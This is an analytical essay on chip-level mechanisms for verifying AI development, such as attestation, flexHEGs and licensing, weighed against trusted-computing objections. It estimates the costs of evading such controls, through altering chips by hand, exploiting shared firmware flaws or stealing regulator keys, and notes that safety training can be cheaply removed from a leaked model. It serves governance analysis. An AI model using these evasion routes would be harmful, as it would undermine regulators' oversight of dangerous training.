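If AI chips had an Owner Override, a company could train a forbidden model on 10,000 of them and have every one report that it was running approved software. The reports would be worthless to the regulator, because the owner is the one being checked. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that the chips' users could themselves be the attackers, and that location checks will work only if owners cannot read the keys. Schoen objected to treating the owner as an attacker, but for AI chips the design is meant to do that, and no compromise will remove the conflict.

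Supporters reply that these owners are unlike the ones Schoen wanted to protect. According to O'Gara and colleagues, only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, typically with very large numbers of advanced chips, and high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023. Such a company has lawyers and can bargain with a regulator, unlike a bank customer with an unusual browser. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) would exempt small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. CNAS suggests building gaming cards so that people cannot combine them into a large AI cluster, which would let governments leave them alone.

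However, the owners are somewhat more numerous and less well known than this suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Most of the rest belong to smaller companies or are in China, and between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Many of the people a rule affects also rent their chips. A start-up that loses access to rented chips has no more bargaining power than the bank's customer.

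A more persuasive argument is that the harm falls on other people. Someone who changes the browser on their PC mostly risks their own money, but if a company trains a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, the victims will be strangers who had no say. The AI chip is closer to Needham's odometer, which protects the next buyer from the current owner by keeping an accurate record. But the argument is only as strong as the evidence that large training runs are dangerous, so Sastry and colleagues want such controls only for risks that justify acting in advance.

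Owners might also prefer attestation to the alternatives. The alternative in 2003 was an ordinary PC that reported nothing, whereas an AI company may face an export ban or a resident inspector. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments which do not trust chip monitoring may demand to see everything the chips run, or may switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. O'Gara and colleagues hope that good monitoring would make wider export controls less necessary, but admit that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing ones, so a buyer could easily end up subject to both monitoring and export controls.

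### Scope expansion

Supporters say the law can keep these mechanisms narrow, and Sastry and colleagues propose that governments periodically review the list of controlled technologies. But the designers also promote the mechanisms' flexibility. O'Gara and colleagues write that researchers cannot foresee every use of such hardware, and they want to give governments and AI developers a set of tools to choose from later.

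David Dalrymple, the inventor of flexHEGs, originally proposed rules that would limit what later rules could do, so that no update could make a chip report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least at first. Somebody would have to define "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to recognise them, and then write firmware that nobody could ever correct. Governments might also decline to limit their own powers.

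Proposals for wider use have already appeared. O'Gara and colleagues mention that chip companies could use the mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service, for example against customers who link cheap gaming cards together for AI training. This use is unrelated to safety and would help a manufacturer charge more for its data-centre chips, much as Anderson expected Microsoft to profit from making it harder to leave Office. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, wants chips to log the retraining of models that anyone can download, and to limit how much computing people can do without attestation. Gomes proposes this for safety reasons, but it would affect many people whose work is far from the frontier of AI.

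Licences are especially easy to use for new purposes, because the chip checks only the signature. A regulator that set out to stop smuggling could later refuse to renew licences for companies that train certain models or have not paid a fine, without changing the chip or its firmware.

Requiring several countries to approve each update would stop Washington from using flexHEGs purely for its own ends, but it would not protect owners from an update that all those governments wanted. The better safeguard is to build chips that only verify and never have to accept an update. Petrie and colleagues consider this the most likely way to keep the spirit of Dalrymple's idea, and argue that it would give governments no coercive power they did not already have. That slightly overstates the case, because a government that can obtain reliable reports can enforce rules it could not check before, as Schoen's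 comparison with the secret ballot suggests. Still, a company that can refuse to report and keep its chips running is in a much stronger position than one that must renew a licence to keep them running.

### The manufacturer's keys

AI chip makers would have a different kind of power from Google's power over phones. Anyone who controls a manufacturer's certificates can, in principle, produce a valid attestation report for a chip that does not exist. Gloria Z calls dependence on these companies the biggest open question. An American regulator may be willing to rely on Nvidia, but a Chinese regulator has little reason to, and a manufacturer's own government could pressure it.

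Supporters want to divide the power to grant licences. Petrie thinks manufacturers should not decide who gets a licence, because they might worry about bad publicity from refusing, and suggests that two-thirds of a group of regulators might have to sign. CNAS would also allow licences that need the agreement of several governments and companies.

This protects owners less than it appears to. In Petrie's design, the regulators' public keys are part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. The manufacturer could therefore release a version that replaced those keys with another regulator's, or removed them, even if the original regulators objected. FlexHEGs would address this by having the guarantee processor accept only updates that all the necessary parties have approved. That would improve on both the licence and the TPM, but the rule would have to work in the first chips sold, because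 otherwise the manufacturer could remove it in an update.

CNAS also tries to reassure readers with familiar examples. It cites the Clipper chip as the kind of design to avoid, mentions that many video games use the TPM against cheating, and praises the iPhone for using such hardware to stop people from installing unauthorised applications. Stallman would have cited the iPhone as a warning, since Apple decides which applications to authorise.

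### Serial numbers

The complaint about identifiers is much weaker in a data centre. Unlike a Pentium III in a home PC, an AI chip may serve thousands of customers in a day, and its number reveals nothing about any of them. The regulator also wants the number for a good reason, to find out whether a chip has disappeared. With Direct Anonymous Attestation, a regulator could count chips by their pseudonyms, but if one pseudonym stopped appearing, an inspector would not know which chip to look for.

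Dalrymple originally hoped that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues dropped this goal because nobody could trust the first flexHEGs without inspecting some of them, and inspectors need a register of owners and addresses. A register of companies is much less sensitive than a register of home PC owners would be, so the exemption for gaming cards matters here too.

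Counters that record how much work a processor has done can also reveal some of the data it is processing, as the CounterSEVeillance attack showed. A regulator that asks for more detailed measurements to make cheating harder may therefore also make it easier to steal an AI company's model or read its customers' data.

### Chips that nobody can check

Weis's worry about hidden functions in a TPM applies equally to an AI chip, and it matters more when the chip's owner is a foreign government. When China accused Nvidia of hiding back doors in the H20, Nvidia could not prove to the Chinese government that there were none, because that government had no way of examining the whole design.

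Petrie and Aarne have a better answer to this objection than the Trusted Computing Group had. A guarantee processor can be small and simple, so its makers could publish the complete design without revealing how the AI chip works. Inspectors could pick finished processors at random, scan them and compare them with the design. Alternatively, each AI chip could have three guarantee processors from different manufacturers that vote on every decision, so that one dishonest manufacturer could not control the result. Open designs for security chips already exist, and a few are used in commercial products.

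But the AI chip beside the guarantee processor would remain secret, and no country can easily check every step in a foreign factory. Trusted execution environments are the only one of the three designs already on sale, but they depend entirely on closed hardware. For the next few years, governments would probably have to choose between a design they can already buy and one they could inspect.

### One song and 10,000 chips

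The Darknet argument, that one unprotected copy of a song can supply everybody, does not apply to large training runs. These need thousands of AI chips, and somebody who removes the controls from one chip has only one unrestricted chip.

A film pirate needs only one successful attempt, but an attacker who wants 10,000 altered AI chips must alter each one. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $5,000 to open a chip's enclosure and alter the chip without setting off its defences. Altering 10,000 chips then costs $50 million. If one attempt in five destroys the chip, the attacker has to start with 12,500, which raises the cost of the work to $62.5 million. At $30,000 each, the 2,500 ruined chips add another $75 million.

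Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a government to alter thousands of chips one at a time. That seems too confident given these figures, since 10,000 chips would cost $300 million to buy and a determined government might well pay another $150 million to alter them. Hiding the work would be harder. If 10,000 of a country's 100,000 chips had visible signs of tampering, inspectors who examined 50 at random would have a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip.

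The attacker may not always need thousands of altered chips. One proposal would prevent large training runs by limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few altered chips could connect clusters meant to be separate, letting unaltered chips do most of the computing. The second virtual machine in the earlier example needs no altered chips. The number of chips required for a dangerous model may also fall as training methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to make hidden data centres the weakest point of any agreement, because satellites can reliably find only those that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

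The comparison with music applies again once training is over, because a finished model is a file that anyone can copy if its developer publishes it or a thief leaks it. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with only ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Controls on large clusters can limit who creates the most powerful models, but not what people do with models already in circulation.

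A flaw that all the chips share would remove the advantage even for training. In this table, a hypothetical attacker spends $2 million to find a mistake in the firmware and then $10 per chip to exploit it.

| Method | Cost for 1 chip | Cost for 10,000 chips | Cost for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter each chip by hand, with no failures | $5,000 | $50 million | $500 million |
| Exploit a mistake in the firmware | About $2 million | $2.1 million | $3 million |

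Exploiting the mistake is very expensive for a single chip, but for 10,000 chips it costs about a twenty-fifth as much as altering them by hand. Nobody has to open an enclosure, so inspectors may find nothing, and whoever discovers the mistake can easily share it with others. Stealing a regulator's key would have a similar effect, because the thief could write a valid licence for any chip. Ansari therefore worries less about governments altering their own chips than about a government planting a back door during design or manufacture, which would affect an entire production run.

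Manufacturers can fix a firmware flaw only on chips that receive the update. Petrie notes that a chip last updated before the fix can run the faulty version indefinitely, and an owner who wants to exploit the flaw will not install the fix. CNAS sees an advantage in licensing because it would force owners to keep their chips up to date. This is a good remedy for shared flaws, but it also removes the main protection against scope expansion, because an owner who has to accept every update also has to accept any new rules it contains.
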